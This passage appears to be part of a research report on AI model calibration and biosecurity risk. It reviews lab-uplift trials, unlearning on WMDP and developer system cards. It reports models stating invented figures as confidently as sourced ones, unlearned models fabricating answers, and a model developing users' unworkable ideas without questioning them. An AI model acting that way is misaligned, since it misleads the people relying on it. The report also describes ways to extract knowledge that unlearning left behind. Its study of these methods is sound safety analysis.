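In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether models also help novices with physical work. The research organisation Active Site ran the trial in the summer of 2025. Its 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet only. Everyone first received four hours of training in using language models. The models ran without safety classifiers, the separate filters that block hazardous requests.

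The five tasks used harmless materials to represent separate steps in producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Three of them (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus) made up the core sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in. Four participants with models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) completed the core sequence.

So few people succeeded that the comparison cannot rule out either a large benefit or a large disadvantage. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. Given how few people succeeded without models, they calculate that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success.

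They therefore pooled the results from all five tasks after the trial and estimated that models make success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely. Under this analysis, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval). For the core sequence alone, the estimate is 1.32, higher than the observed 0.79 because the analysis also draws on the other tasks and on partial successes within the sequence, where participants with models usually did somewhat better. The results favour a modest benefit, with about an 85% probability that models help at all on a typical task.

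The clearest gain was in growing cells, where 68.8% of participants with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without. This difference just missed statistical significance, but it was significant among people who attended at least 35 of the sessions. Participants with models also succeeded about six days sooner. More than half of those without models succeeded with no teacher, although experts had expected the task to be hard for novices because it depends on tacit knowledge. This is some evidence that tacit knowledge is not a strong barrier, at least for basic skills.

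Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and recorded how far each participant got. A larger share of the group with models completed each step, except the final step of assembling DNA. This partial progress doesn't help someone who has only eight weeks if the procedure still fails, but someone with more time may eventually get past a late step where they were stuck.

Other features of the trial limit how far its results apply to real projects. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did the tasks separately instead of joining them into one project. These conditions made the work easier than it would be for someone starting from nothing. But models could be more useful than they were in 2025 if they were newer, or if users had more practice or time.

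### Wrong advice in the laboratory

The step-by-step results suggest that models helped participants get started more than they helped with exact details. Participants could get usable instructions for growing cells, but assembling DNA required choosing exact fragments and reagents from lists that included irrelevant ones, and the models often supplied wrong sequences and reagents. Participants with models first requested materials sooner than those without, but requested the correct materials at similar rates.

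The argument about hazard predicts that confidence labels matter for this kind of task. The models gave people answers quickly, but a wrong answer cancelled the advantage of speed. If the models had reliably marked their doubtful choices, participants could have used the time they saved to check them. Whether that would have raised the success rate depends on what sources they could check against. The people restricted to the internet did no better at requesting the right materials, so an ordinary search would have corrected the doubtful choices only if it tended to be right where the models were wrong.

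Each failure also set participants back less than it would somebody working in secret. They had unlimited attempts, did not pay for materials, and usually learned within a day whether they had assembled the DNA correctly. The calculations on the cost of checking suggest that somebody who paid for every attempt and risked exposure with each one would have had more to gain from labels.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, November 2026) reports a new analysis of the participants' transcripts by SecureBio and the research institute RAND. The researchers found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, and concluded that a lack of tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. This weakens the interpretation that the models already supplied the information and novices merely lacked the skill to use it. Models that made fewer errors, or errors that users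 could spot, might therefore help novices more than these models did.

Rodriguez and colleagues illustrate their analysis with a chart in which the accuracy of advice rises between mid-2025 and 2026, and an example in which a 2026 model makes correct recommendations where a mid-2025 model made wrong ones. If that improvement is general, model errors now provide less protection than they did during the trial. A better result with newer models would not by itself show that calibration was the cause, because more accurate advice would have a similar effect to better marking of errors.

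Between the second week and the eighth, participants with models grew more sceptical and came to think that the models had helped them less, while those without came to think that models would have helped them more. Both groups most often named YouTube as the most helpful resource. But general scepticism is less useful than knowing which answers are wrong, because it also lowers a user's trust in the right ones. Participants who used models more heavily were not clearly more successful at growing cells.

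### Whether people heed signs of doubt

An experiment with easier questions gives more direct evidence on whether people use confidence cues. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people questions with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The participants never saw the model's numerical confidence, so they had to judge from the text. Like the novices in the biology trials, most lacked expertise in the subjects of the multiple-choice questions, which came from a test that is hard for non-specialists.

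People who read the models' usual explanations overestimated how often the answers were right. Their judgements also separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the models' internal probabilities did. Steyvers and colleagues call this difference the discrimination gap, and they call the mismatch between people's confidence and the model's confidence the calibration gap. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

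The researchers then had the models write explanations of three lengths, worded to express low, medium or high confidence. People's confidence changed with the wording, and both gaps narrowed when the wording matched the model's internal confidence. A person who cannot judge an answer can therefore still use an accurate "I'm not sure", which counts against the objection that confidence labels are useless to novices.

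The experiment used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all now old, and asked people to judge answers rather than act on them. Someone who lowers their estimate from 90% to 60% after reading a hedge may go ahead anyway. The value of a label depends on how often this happens. Suppose that a user of Model B always acts on the marked answers but heeds only some of the warnings implied by a missing mark, and acts on the rest of the unmarked answers as well. The last column uses the earlier payoffs, in which a right answer gains 1 and a wrong one loses 4:

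| Warnings heeded | Answers acted on | Selective accuracy | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 60% | −100 |
| 50% | 75 | 72% | −30 |
| 80% | 60 | 84% | 12 |
| 90% | 55 | 89% | 26 |
| All | 50 | 96% | 40 |

The user gains only by heeding more than about 71% of the warnings. A user who ignores one warning in five loses more than two-thirds of the gain the labels could have provided. A program that applied the filter for them would avoid this loss.

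### Answers that replace "I don't know"

People may stop admitting ignorance once they see a model's answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested this in five experiments with 3,132 participants. The researchers asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and let participants decline to answer. They chose questions that the model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong, so following its advice was a mistake rather than a sensible way to save effort.

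The table shows the share of questions that people declined to answer. In the versions with payment, people gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and received nothing for declining.

| Study | How people got advice | Payment | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | On request, from a live model | No | 36% | 6% |
| 1b | On request, from recorded answers | No | 44% | 3% |
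| 2 | On request | No | 17% | 1% |
| 2 | On request | Yes | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | On request, with reminders of any payment | No | 32% | 2% |
| 3 | On request, with reminders of any payment | Yes | 41% | 8% |
| 4 | Shown automatically | No | 35% | 1% |
| 4 | Shown automatically | Yes | 39% | 7% |

Access to advice greatly reduced "I don't know" answers in every version. Across the versions without payment in Studies 2 to 4, correct answers also fell, from 27.5% to 9.2%. Some people must have given up answers they would otherwise have got right, rather than using the advice only to fill gaps in their knowledge.

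In Study 2, without payment, people who had no AI reported an average confidence of 29.6 out of 100 and got 28% of the questions right, so their average confidence was close to their accuracy. People with access to AI reported 75.9 and got 10% right. With payment, people with access to AI reported 73.5 and got 17% right. When gains and losses are equal, answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 50%, so people who believed their own ratings had reason to answer. Their mistake was to take a fluent answer as a sign that they knew enough.

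The reported shares imply that the participants with AI and payment lost about 6 cents per question on average in Study 2, while those without AI lost about 1 cent. Both groups would have done better by declining every question. Payment made people ask for advice less often and answer more accurately when AI was available, but the sums were small. The experiments don't show how people would behave if an error could injure them or send them to prison.

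In the earlier argument, a user who receives "I don't know" loses nothing that a random guess would have given them. These results suggest that a confident guess can be worse than useless to real users, because it may replace their own right answer with a wrong one and make them more confident in it. Abstaining leaves the user's own judgement alone, so it is more valuable to every user, including a malicious one, than the earlier argument implied.

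The experiments also give some support to Scale AI's suggestion that plausible wrong answers can mislead people who would otherwise hold back. They equally support the objection that such answers would harm legitimate users, since the participants were ordinary people with no bad intentions. The effect might also wear off when people can see that the answers have failed. Participants in the Active Site trial came to think less of the models' help after seeing their attempts fail, but those in the film experiments had no laboratory result to contradict the model.

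Marcoccia and colleagues varied whether people had access to advice, not how confident the advice sounded. Their study doesn't show whether people would have said "I don't know" more often if the model had admitted doubt, or what happens when advice is usually right. Newer models, including GPT-5.5, often answered most of the film questions correctly, although every model the researchers tried failed on the hardest one.

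These results are compatible with those of Zhang and colleagues, even though participants in that study seem to have trusted models too little. The models were better than the users on most of the biology tests but much worse on the film questions. In both cases, people had trouble telling when to trust the model. Informative confidence would help with both mistakes if users responded to it as they did in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues.

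### Accuracy and confidence in the two novice trials

Both novice trials compared people who had access to models with people who did not. Neither trial varied how well the models signalled their own errors, and the main results include no measure of the models' confidence. The estimates therefore combine the effects of everything the models provided, including facts, explanations, error correction and any signs of doubt in the text.

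A comparison of this kind could give the same result for different reasons. Suppose that 10% of novices complete a task using the internet alone and 20% complete it using Model B. The extra successes might come entirely from Model B's right answers, in which case Model A would help just as much. Or they might come mainly from the marks, in which case Model A might raise the success rate only to 12%. Researchers would have to compare users of the two models directly to find out which explanation is correct.

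The small benefit in the laboratory doesn't show that confidence is unimportant, because the published results don't show how often the models gave warnings about their wrong recommendations or whether participants ignored them. If the models rarely gave such warnings, the trial measured what novices achieve with largely unmarked errors. If they often did and participants ignored them, the result would be evidence that warnings add little for novices working by hand.

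Both teams kept logs of what participants asked the models, and Rodriguez and colleagues have already used the laboratory transcripts to study wrong advice. Researchers could also mark where a model expressed doubt in these logs and check whether participants were less likely to follow that advice. The result would be hard to interpret, because models probably hedge more on difficult questions, where people would fail more often anyway.

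The results of both trials reflect how the models of 2025 expressed doubt as well as how accurate they were. Participants in both trials could use o3. SecureBio's experts later found that o3 was less likely than the pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 to state the limits of its knowledge without being asked. A newer model could therefore help novices more than these trials suggest, even on questions where it is no more accurate.

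## Knowledge left after unlearning or refusal training

The models in both novice trials gave wrong advice by accident, but developers can also try to make a model ignorant of a hazardous subject on purpose. A model can still have some answers that a user could rely on when it scores close to chance on WMDP, which is the result developers usually count as a success.

### What each safeguard changes

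Refusal training changes a model's behaviour but leaves most of its knowledge in place. In filtering, developers remove documents about a subject from the data before training so that the model has little chance to learn it. Unlearning changes the parameters of a model that has already learned the subject, so that it can no longer produce what it knew.

Refusal training may not affect a WMDP score. Li and colleagues treat the most probable of the four option letters as the model's answer, so a model that would decline the question in conversation still gets credit for knowing the answer.

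Refusal-trained models can also be confident about their own behavior. Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, asked four models to predict whether they would refuse a request. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 95.7% of the time, with an ECE of 0.017, while Llama 3.1 405B was right 80.0% of the time, with an ECE of 0.216. Confidence about refusal doesn't help a user filter answers, because a model that is certain it will refuse may or may not know the answer.

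Unlearning researchers want a model that behaves as if it had never seen the hazardous material. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) explains that they usually check whether scores on that material fall to chance, or to the level of a model trained without it, while other scores stay about the same. Chance on WMDP is 25%. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) treats lower accuracy as more successful forgetting. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) and *UnlearningSoup* (2026) also rely on accuracy, on WMDP and on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Accuracy is easy to measure and to compare between papers.

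### Twenty-seven known answers in a thousand

Suppose that an unlearned model still knows the answers to 27 of 1,000 four-option questions and guesses at the other 973. Its expected score is:

- 27 + 973 / 4 = 270.25 right answers, or 27.0%

A model that guessed at every question would score between 22.3% and 27.7% on 95% of tests of this length. The first model's score of 27.0% is therefore no evidence that it knows anything.

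Now suppose the model is most confident about the 27 answers it knows. The table shows what a user would get by keeping only the model's most confident answers.

| Answers kept | Right, if the model knows 27 | Right, if the model knows none |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | 27 (100%) | about 7 (25%) |
| 100 | about 45 (45%) | 25 (25%) |
| 500 | about 145 (29%) | 125 (25%) |
| 1,000 | about 270 (27%) | 250 (25%) |

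The chance that 27 guesses would all be right is 0.25²⁷, or about one in 18 quadrillion. Even an imperfect ranking can reveal that the model still has knowledge. If the top 27 answers included only 15 of the known answers and 12 guesses, about 18 would be right, and pure guessing would do that well only about six times in a million.

Because the known answers are only a tenth of all the right ones, AUROC would be 0.55, which looks like almost no discrimination. The knowledge shows up clearly only at the left end of the risk-coverage curve.

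Averaging probabilities doesn't solve the problem either. *RepSelect* (2026) measures the probability a model gives the correct answer, which can reveal knowledge too weak to change the model's choice. But if the model in the example gave the correct option a probability of 100% on the 27 questions it knew and 25% on the rest, the average would again be 27.0%.

Twenty-seven dependable answers may pose little danger if they are scattered at random across the subject, because the chance that they include three particular facts a project needs is about 0.002%. They are more dangerous if unlearning has missed a whole topic, because a user is then more likely to find several related facts.

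### Unlearning results on WMDP

Li and colleagues published an unlearning method along with the benchmark in 2024. They called it CUT in an early version of their paper, and later studies credit them with a related method called RMU. CUT pushes a model's internal activations on hazardous text in a direction associated with being a novice, while keeping its activations on ordinary text close to what they were.

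| Model | WMDP-Bio, before and after | WMDP-Cyber, before and after | MMLU, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 65.5% and 29.3% | 42.9% and 24.9% | 58.5% and 57.0% |
| Yi-34B | 76.3% and 30.9% | 45.8% and 29.2% | 72.9% and 69.0% |

These reductions were large and came with little loss of general knowledge, but the biology scores stayed a few points above chance. If retained answers accounted for all of that excess, Zephyr would still retain the answers to 5.7% of the biology questions and Yi to 7.9%, two to three times the share in the invented example.

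Li and colleagues also looked for knowledge that the models' answers might not reveal. They trained a simple classifier to pick the right option from the unlearned models' activations, and it did only slightly better than chance. They also tested the models on 122 biology questions that they had judged too sensitive to publish, and accuracy was similar to accuracy on WMDP both before and after unlearning. Both results suggest that CUT did more than hide the knowledge. However, they are averages, so they could miss a few answers that the models still knew.

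CUT also removed knowledge that developers would want to keep. Scores fell sharply on MMLU's virology and computer security questions. Li and colleagues did not try to unlearn chemistry, because they were unsure the benefit would justify the loss of general ability.

Later tests of unlearning are less encouraging. *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Knowledge?* (2025) found that some knowledge persisted, and *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) measured what remained in models' internal representations. *Tackling Fake Forgetting through Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) judges forgetting by whether the right answer drops out of the model's set of plausible answers. Accuracy can't measure this, because a model that always ranked the right answer second would score zero.

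In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) tested whether someone could infer a removed fact from related facts that remained in the model. They used 200 everyday facts for each of two small open models, and another language model judged whether the removed fact could be inferred. By this measure, unlearning was in most cases at least 20% less effective than when they tested only the removed fact. For example, one model became unsure that an architecture firm had created a building in Toronto, but it still linked the firm to the company that owned the building.

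Facts the models held with low confidence contributed to these inferences. When Wei and colleagues counted only facts held with high confidence, unlearning looked more effective. A risk-coverage curve for separate questions could therefore also understate how much knowledge remains, because it doesn't show what a user could work out by combining uncertain answers.

### Models that never saw the material

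In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some of them on data without the documents that filters had flagged as related to hazardous biology. The stronger of the two filters removed 8–9% of all documents. Filtering added less than 1% to the training computation and did not appear to harm the models' other abilities.

O'Brien and colleagues also found that models can do well on WMDP-Bio without knowing the answers. Always choosing the longest option gets 46% right. They set aside the 405 questions, out of 1,273, that three other models answered correctly from the options alone, and called the remaining 868 the robust set.

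| Training data | Accuracy on the 405 questions set aside | Accuracy on the 868 robust questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Weaker filter | 56.8% | 33.9% |
| Stronger filter | 49.1% | 34.7% |

On the robust set, filtering roughly halved the gap between the model's score and chance. O'Brien and colleagues also ran a version of the test that measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately, without showing it the options together. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version.

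These results cast doubt on 25% as the target for unlearning. A model that had seen very little of the hazardous material still got about 34% of the robust questions right. It probably used general biology to rule out some options, although the filters may have missed some documents. An unlearned model that scores 25% on the same questions may therefore have lost some general knowledge or reasoning as well.

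A lower multiple-choice score doesn't always mean less knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, which disrupts a trained model's processing of hazardous text. Circuit breaking gave slightly lower scores than filtering on the multiple-choice questions, but slightly higher scores when the models could not compare the answer options.

Shortcuts could also distort a risk-coverage curve. If a model is most confident on questions whose options give away the answer, those answers will look like leftover knowledge even though they reflect test-taking skill. The curve would be better evidence of leftover knowledge if it covered only the robust questions or came from the version without visible options.

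Removed knowledge can sometimes be recovered, but O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering pretraining data makes this far harder than methods applied after training do. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites later studies with the same result. Filtering doesn't stop a model from using a document that someone gives it, although O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can search for such documents may gain little from the model. But as with the ten-fact project, if a filtered model's answers identified the facts it lacks, that person would learn what to look for.

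### Confidence after unlearning

A limited literature search found no risk-coverage curve or AUROC for separating right from wrong answers by a model after unlearning on WMDP, but the search did not cover every recent paper in full. *Compared to What?* (2026) examines the related problem of whether measures such as the probability of the correct answer can distinguish present, absent and suppressed knowledge. Its tests use facts that the researchers had taught to the models.

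The closest study of WMDP is by Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*. They applied nine unlearning methods to small open models and asked the models about the biology they were supposed to have forgotten. The table shows how often some of the models declined to answer or said they were uncertain, and how often they did so again when asked a second time. (Gu and colleagues call this rejection, which combines refusal and abstention.)

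| Model | Declined at first | Declined both times |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| RMU | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| RMU, then trained to say "I don't know" | 63.4% | 26.2% |
| RMU, then ReVa | 60.9% | 45.4% |

RMU removed knowledge effectively, but the model's answers almost never indicated that anything was missing and were often made up. Training the model to answer "I don't know" helped at first, but most of those replies changed when the researchers asked again. ReVa, the method Gu and colleagues propose, gave more consistent results by moving the model's activations towards those it has when it declines to answer a question.

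A model that says "I don't know" may still have the knowledge. One method trained a model to give this reply without first removing the knowledge, and the model still did well on multiple-choice questions about the same material. In the terms used earlier, the reply worked as a refusal even though it was worded as an abstention.

A third group of methods trains a model away from the correct answers. Models trained this way became extremely confident, putting nearly all their probability on a few first words. When Gu and colleagues added "I don't know" as a fifth option, the models chose it often, but they chose the fifth option about as often when it was an irrelevant sentence about the weather in California. With the options shuffled, one model chose "I don't know" 19.2% of the time and the irrelevant sentence 17.7% of the time, both close to the 20% expected by chance.

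Other researchers correct a model's confidence scores before using them to judge what it still knows. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) reports that this correction reduced expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.144 to 0.062 for Qwen3.5-27B. Wei and colleagues made a similar correction, but report calibration for their two original models and not for each unlearned version. If unlearning changes how confidence relates to correctness, a correction made before unlearning may no longer work.

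### Whether confident errors protect

If unlearning scrambles a model's confidence, the 27 known answers in the example are scattered among the guesses. A user who keeps the 27 most confident answers then gets about seven right, and the 27.0% score is a fair measure of the model's usefulness.

The results from Gu and colleagues don't establish that this happens. A model can be too confident about everything and still rank its answers well, as the overconfident version of Model B does. The most overconfident models in the study also tended to produce repeated symbols, which a user would recognise as a failure, and they lost so much general knowledge that a developer would have little reason to release them.

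Fluent errors like those from RMU could offer more protection, since they might mislead an isolated novice in the way Scale AI suggested. But even if the model's stated confidence is useless, agreement among its repeated answers could still reveal some of the knowledge it retains.

These errors would also mislead people with harmless questions. Gu and colleagues give the example of Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn because of its heart risks. After unlearning with RMU, a model invented a description of the drug. A patient who asked about it would have no warning that the model had lost the facts. In experiments by Li and colleagues, basic virology knowledge was also lost, which suggests that students could be misled in the same way.

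An unlearned model that answers "I don't know" is safer for these users. It also fits a proposal by Li and colleagues to give the public the unlearned model and approved researchers the original, because a researcher who gets that answer has a reason to apply for access.

However, honest abstention can also expose whatever unlearning has missed. Suppose the model in the example abstains on 600 of the 973 questions it can't answer, and on none of the 27 it can. About 120 of its 400 answers are right, or 30%, which is little help. If it abstains on all 973, it gives only the 27 right answers. Unlearning therefore has to be more thorough for a model that is better at abstaining when it doesn't have the answer.

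## How safety frameworks and system cards treat calibration

Before releasing a model, a developer has to judge how dangerous it would be if its safeguards failed. The largest developers have written safety frameworks that set capability thresholds for stronger safeguards, and they publish their test results in system cards. None of the thresholds compared below mentions calibration, but some of the evidence used to judge whether a model has reached them does. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which came out in April, lists "poor calibration" among the weaknesses behind its finding that the model had not reached the threshold for novel weapons.

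### Thresholds based on outcomes

Each threshold describes what somebody could do with a model's help, or what the model could do alone. The table's definitions for Anthropic come from its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 and its *Risk Report* (2026). The others paraphrase OpenAI's April 2025 framework and Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework, which the companies may have revised since.

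| Developer | Chemical and biological, lower threshold | Chemical and biological, upper threshold | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CB-1: significantly helps people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and use, a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage | CB-2: can replace the scarce experts a well-resourced team would need to develop a novel weapon | Not among the four catastrophic risks in the February 2026 report |
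| OpenAI | High: gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat | Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does the work without people | High: removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without people |
| Google DeepMind | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | No separate threshold | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |

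A model could cross most of these thresholds either by making few errors or by flagging its errors well enough for a user to avoid them. OpenAI's thresholds for work done without people come closest to requiring a model to recognise its own mistakes, because no person would be there to catch them. Even these thresholds don't specify how to measure that ability.

Definitions based on outcomes cover every way a model might help, but they leave a lot to interpretation. When Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview, it defined CB-2 as significant help to threat actors such as moderately resourced teams with expert support. It acknowledged that many models already met this definition literally by making people more productive, but it had in mind something larger, like continuous access to a world-leading expert. By the time it assessed Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it had rewritten the definition around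 replacing scarce experts. The new wording makes calibration more relevant, since part of an expert's value is knowing which ideas will fail.

Anthropic also restricts models for reasons outside these thresholds. It withheld Mythos Preview from general release because of the model's hacking abilities, and noted that its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains CB-1 and CB-2, did not require this.

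Public guidance seems to have the same gap. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, calls for developers to define risk levels in terms of model capabilities. It lists a tendency to hallucinate among the traits developers should consider, but does not appear to call for data on how well a model's confidence tracks its correctness on hazardous subjects. Anthropic's compliance framework for the code uses the same CB-1 and CB-2 definitions.

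In 2024, the US standards agency NIST published a risk profile for generative AI. It lists confidently stated falsehoods and access to weapons information as separate risks, and does not appear to address whether the first might limit the second. The British AISI reports on cyber capability discussed earlier focus on success rates and computing budgets.

### Three meanings of "calibration"

The Mythos Preview card uses the word "calibration" for three different weaknesses. For the one behind the CB-2 finding, experts found that the model misjudged how complex a workable experiment should be, tended to over-engineer, and was bad at telling feasible plans from infeasible ones. This weakness is in the model's expert judgement, and a model whose answers given with 80% confidence were right 80% of the time could still design an experiment too complicated to work. None of the card's chemical and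 biological tests compares the model's stated probabilities with how often it was right.

The second use is closer to this report's definition. Expert red teamers, who tried to get harmful help from the model, complained of "poor confidence calibration" because the model stated speculative predictions as confidently as established steps in a procedure. If the speculative statements were wrong more often, the problem was mainly poor discrimination. As with Model A, users had no way to tell the model's weaker answers from its stronger ones.

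Finally, graders in one trial described a "calibration failure" when the model developed users' unworkable ideas without questioning them. The problem is partly a tendency to avoid contradicting the user. A model might identify an idea as bad and still not say so.

### Expert ratings and critical failures

More than a dozen experts red-teamed Mythos Preview and rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). The median rating was 2, which means the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two biology experts gave it a 3, comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and nobody gave it a 4. Anthropic treats a median of 2 as a meaningful sign of CB-1 capability. For CB-2, it looks for a 4 from at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three.

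Several experts found the model most helpful on subjects they knew least about. One cautioned that this might partly be because errors are hard to recognise outside one's own field. If so, the ratings themselves depend on calibration, because an expert who misses the errors may overrate the help. Another evaluator did notice errors, and reported technical suggestions that would have guaranteed failure.

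In an uplift trial, biologists with PhDs but no weapons experience had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for producing a known virus. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any of which would ruin the procedure. The table shows the average number they found.

| Who wrote the protocols | Number | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
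| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working as an agent | 5 | 4.0 |

The biologists with Mythos Preview did significantly better than six who had only the internet. But the best of their protocols still had two critical failures, and all but two had at least four. The comparison between models is slightly inexact because the Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three.

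Anthropic would have considered the result notable if the average had fallen below 1.8, or 10% of the possible failures. Even at that average, only 0.9¹⁸ = 15% of protocols would have no failures, assuming failures are independent and equally likely at each of the 18 points. At the observed average of 4.3, 0.7% would have none.

This trial shows that better error signals could reduce critical failures even if the model's first answers did not improve. If the model had marked its doubtful steps and the biologists had found and repaired 58% of the failures, the average number of critical failures per protocol would have fallen from 4.3 to 1.8. If they had repaired 80%, the average would have fallen to about 0.9, and about 41% of the protocols would have had no critical failures, again assuming that failures are independent. These are best cases, since the biologists would have needed a better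 source for each repair. Anthropic adds that a large gap would remain between even a perfect written protocol and carrying it out.

In a second trial, ten biologists used the model to plan a catastrophic biological scenario. Graders found that no plan was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. Experts, however, could consistently construct largely feasible scenarios, so Anthropic concluded that the model amplified abilities its users already had.

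Mythos Preview did well on the knowledge tests, however. It scored 57.4% on the Virology Capabilities Test, against an expert average of 22.1%, and passed Anthropic's mark for notable performance on two long virology tasks. Because these scores were so high, Anthropic had to rely largely on experts' assessments of the model's judgement to conclude that it fell short of CB-2. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 had already warned in February that confidently ruling out its most serious weapons threshold was increasingly difficult.

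### Mythos 5 and the border of the threshold

Anthropic found the next decision, on CB-2, much less clear. It placed Mythos 5 near the border and judged that the model could probably speed up expert teams working on novel weapons and materially raise their chances of success. The strongest evidence came from a harmless exercise in which six pairs, each with one biologist and one language-model specialist, planned how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Two of the three pairs with a general biologist beat all three pairs with a plant-disease specialist. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, but the pairs finished in 16 hours.

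The evidence against CB-2 again included poor calibration. Reviewers repeatedly forced the model to revise or withdraw optimistic plans. In the chemical tests, it gave figures with the same confidence whether it had found them in a source, estimated them from other figures or made them up. The red-teamers reported that they could tell the difference only by recalculating the figures themselves. This is the clearest example of poor discrimination in the cards, and it made the answers more work to check, because a user had to verify sound figures along with invented ones.

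The same users also got different estimates when they asked again, and biology reviewers found that separate sessions gave inconsistent estimates of the same quantities. The work on repeated answers suggests that such inconsistency can reveal some of the uncertainty a model does not state. Anthropic does not report whether the invented figures varied more than the sourced ones, so the card does not show how much asking repeatedly would help.

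One of Anthropic's tests does measure discrimination directly. Models had to give the probability that each of 1,000 modified shells of a harmless type of virus used in gene therapy would assemble correctly. The score was AUROC, and Mythos 5 had the highest median of any model tested under every condition. Anthropic counted this result among the strongest evidence for CB-2 capability, and noted that such predictions can raise the share of experiments that work. In the earlier example, confidence labels similarly cut the number of tests per success from 18 to five. However, the test measures how well a model ranks candidate designs, not how well it identifies its own factual errors.

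Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 did not cross the threshold, mainly because the model rarely produced new ideas and had poor strategic judgement. Anthropic still judged the risk from novel weapons to be low, but higher than for any previous model. It restricted advanced biology research in the public version, Claude Fable 5, and began a programme to give vetted users fuller access. This is close to the policy of keeping a model calibrated and restricting who can use it.

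### Mythos 5.1 and later models

The Mythos 5.1 card, published on 1 September 2026, lists "poor technical calibration" as a separate disqualifying weakness, alongside weak ideas, poor strategic judgement and occasional misrepresentation of the scientific literature. The term covers expert judgement as well as stated confidence. Anthropic means that the model gets the level of detail in protocols wrong, gives estimates without hedging, and makes plans that ignore limits such as laboratory space and staff.

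The red team found dose and yield figures that turned out to be guesses, and errors of a factor of ten or more. Users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch such errors, while others carried them forward. The protection that poor calibration provides therefore depends on the user, as the earlier comparison between novices and trained groups suggested. CB-2 concerns well-resourced teams, which can challenge much of what a model tells them. Poor calibration should hinder them mainly in the specialty they lack, where they would rely on the model in place of an expert.

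Some observations do not support the finding. Anthropic's staff scientists, who joined the red teaming for the first time, reported that Mythos 5.1 pushed back on weak ideas and helped them sort good options from bad ones. Their plans still had significant gaps. Anthropic also found that better prompting and supporting software partly reduced the model's weaknesses, though not its lack of new ideas or its gaps in knowledge. A skilled user may therefore get better-calibrated help than the card describes.

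Outside reviewers of the public evidence agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably did not cross CB-2, but they criticised how Anthropic reached this finding. They argued that it relied too much on slow, subjective judgements by a small group of experts, possibly fewer than ten, of whom only three assessed chemical weapons. Two of those three rated the model 3, meaning comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and the third rated it 0. The median is 3, but one more rating of 0 would have lowered it to 1.5.

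The reviewers also suspected that one automated test understated the model's ability. They estimated that the people the model was compared with had two to ten times as many resources. They wanted more experts, new automated tests and an independent check of Anthropic's reasoning on chemical and biological risk. Three weeks after Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, its *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) announced that external evaluators, including Frontier Design and METR, had tested the new model before release. Frontier Design had already run the crop-disease exercise for Mythos 5.1, so its involvement alone doesn't provide the independent check of the overall finding that the reviewers wanted.

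Like the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats its model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capability, partly because Opus 5.5 did not improve on several of the weaknesses that had disqualified Mythos 5.1. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Announcements*. Goel's *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* reports the company's claim that the biology safeguards on Fable 5.2 are as robust as those on Fable 5.1 and block fewer requests unnecessarily. The claim is about safeguards, and a model could have equally strong safeguards while becoming better at marking its errors.

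### Whether better calibration should count as more risk

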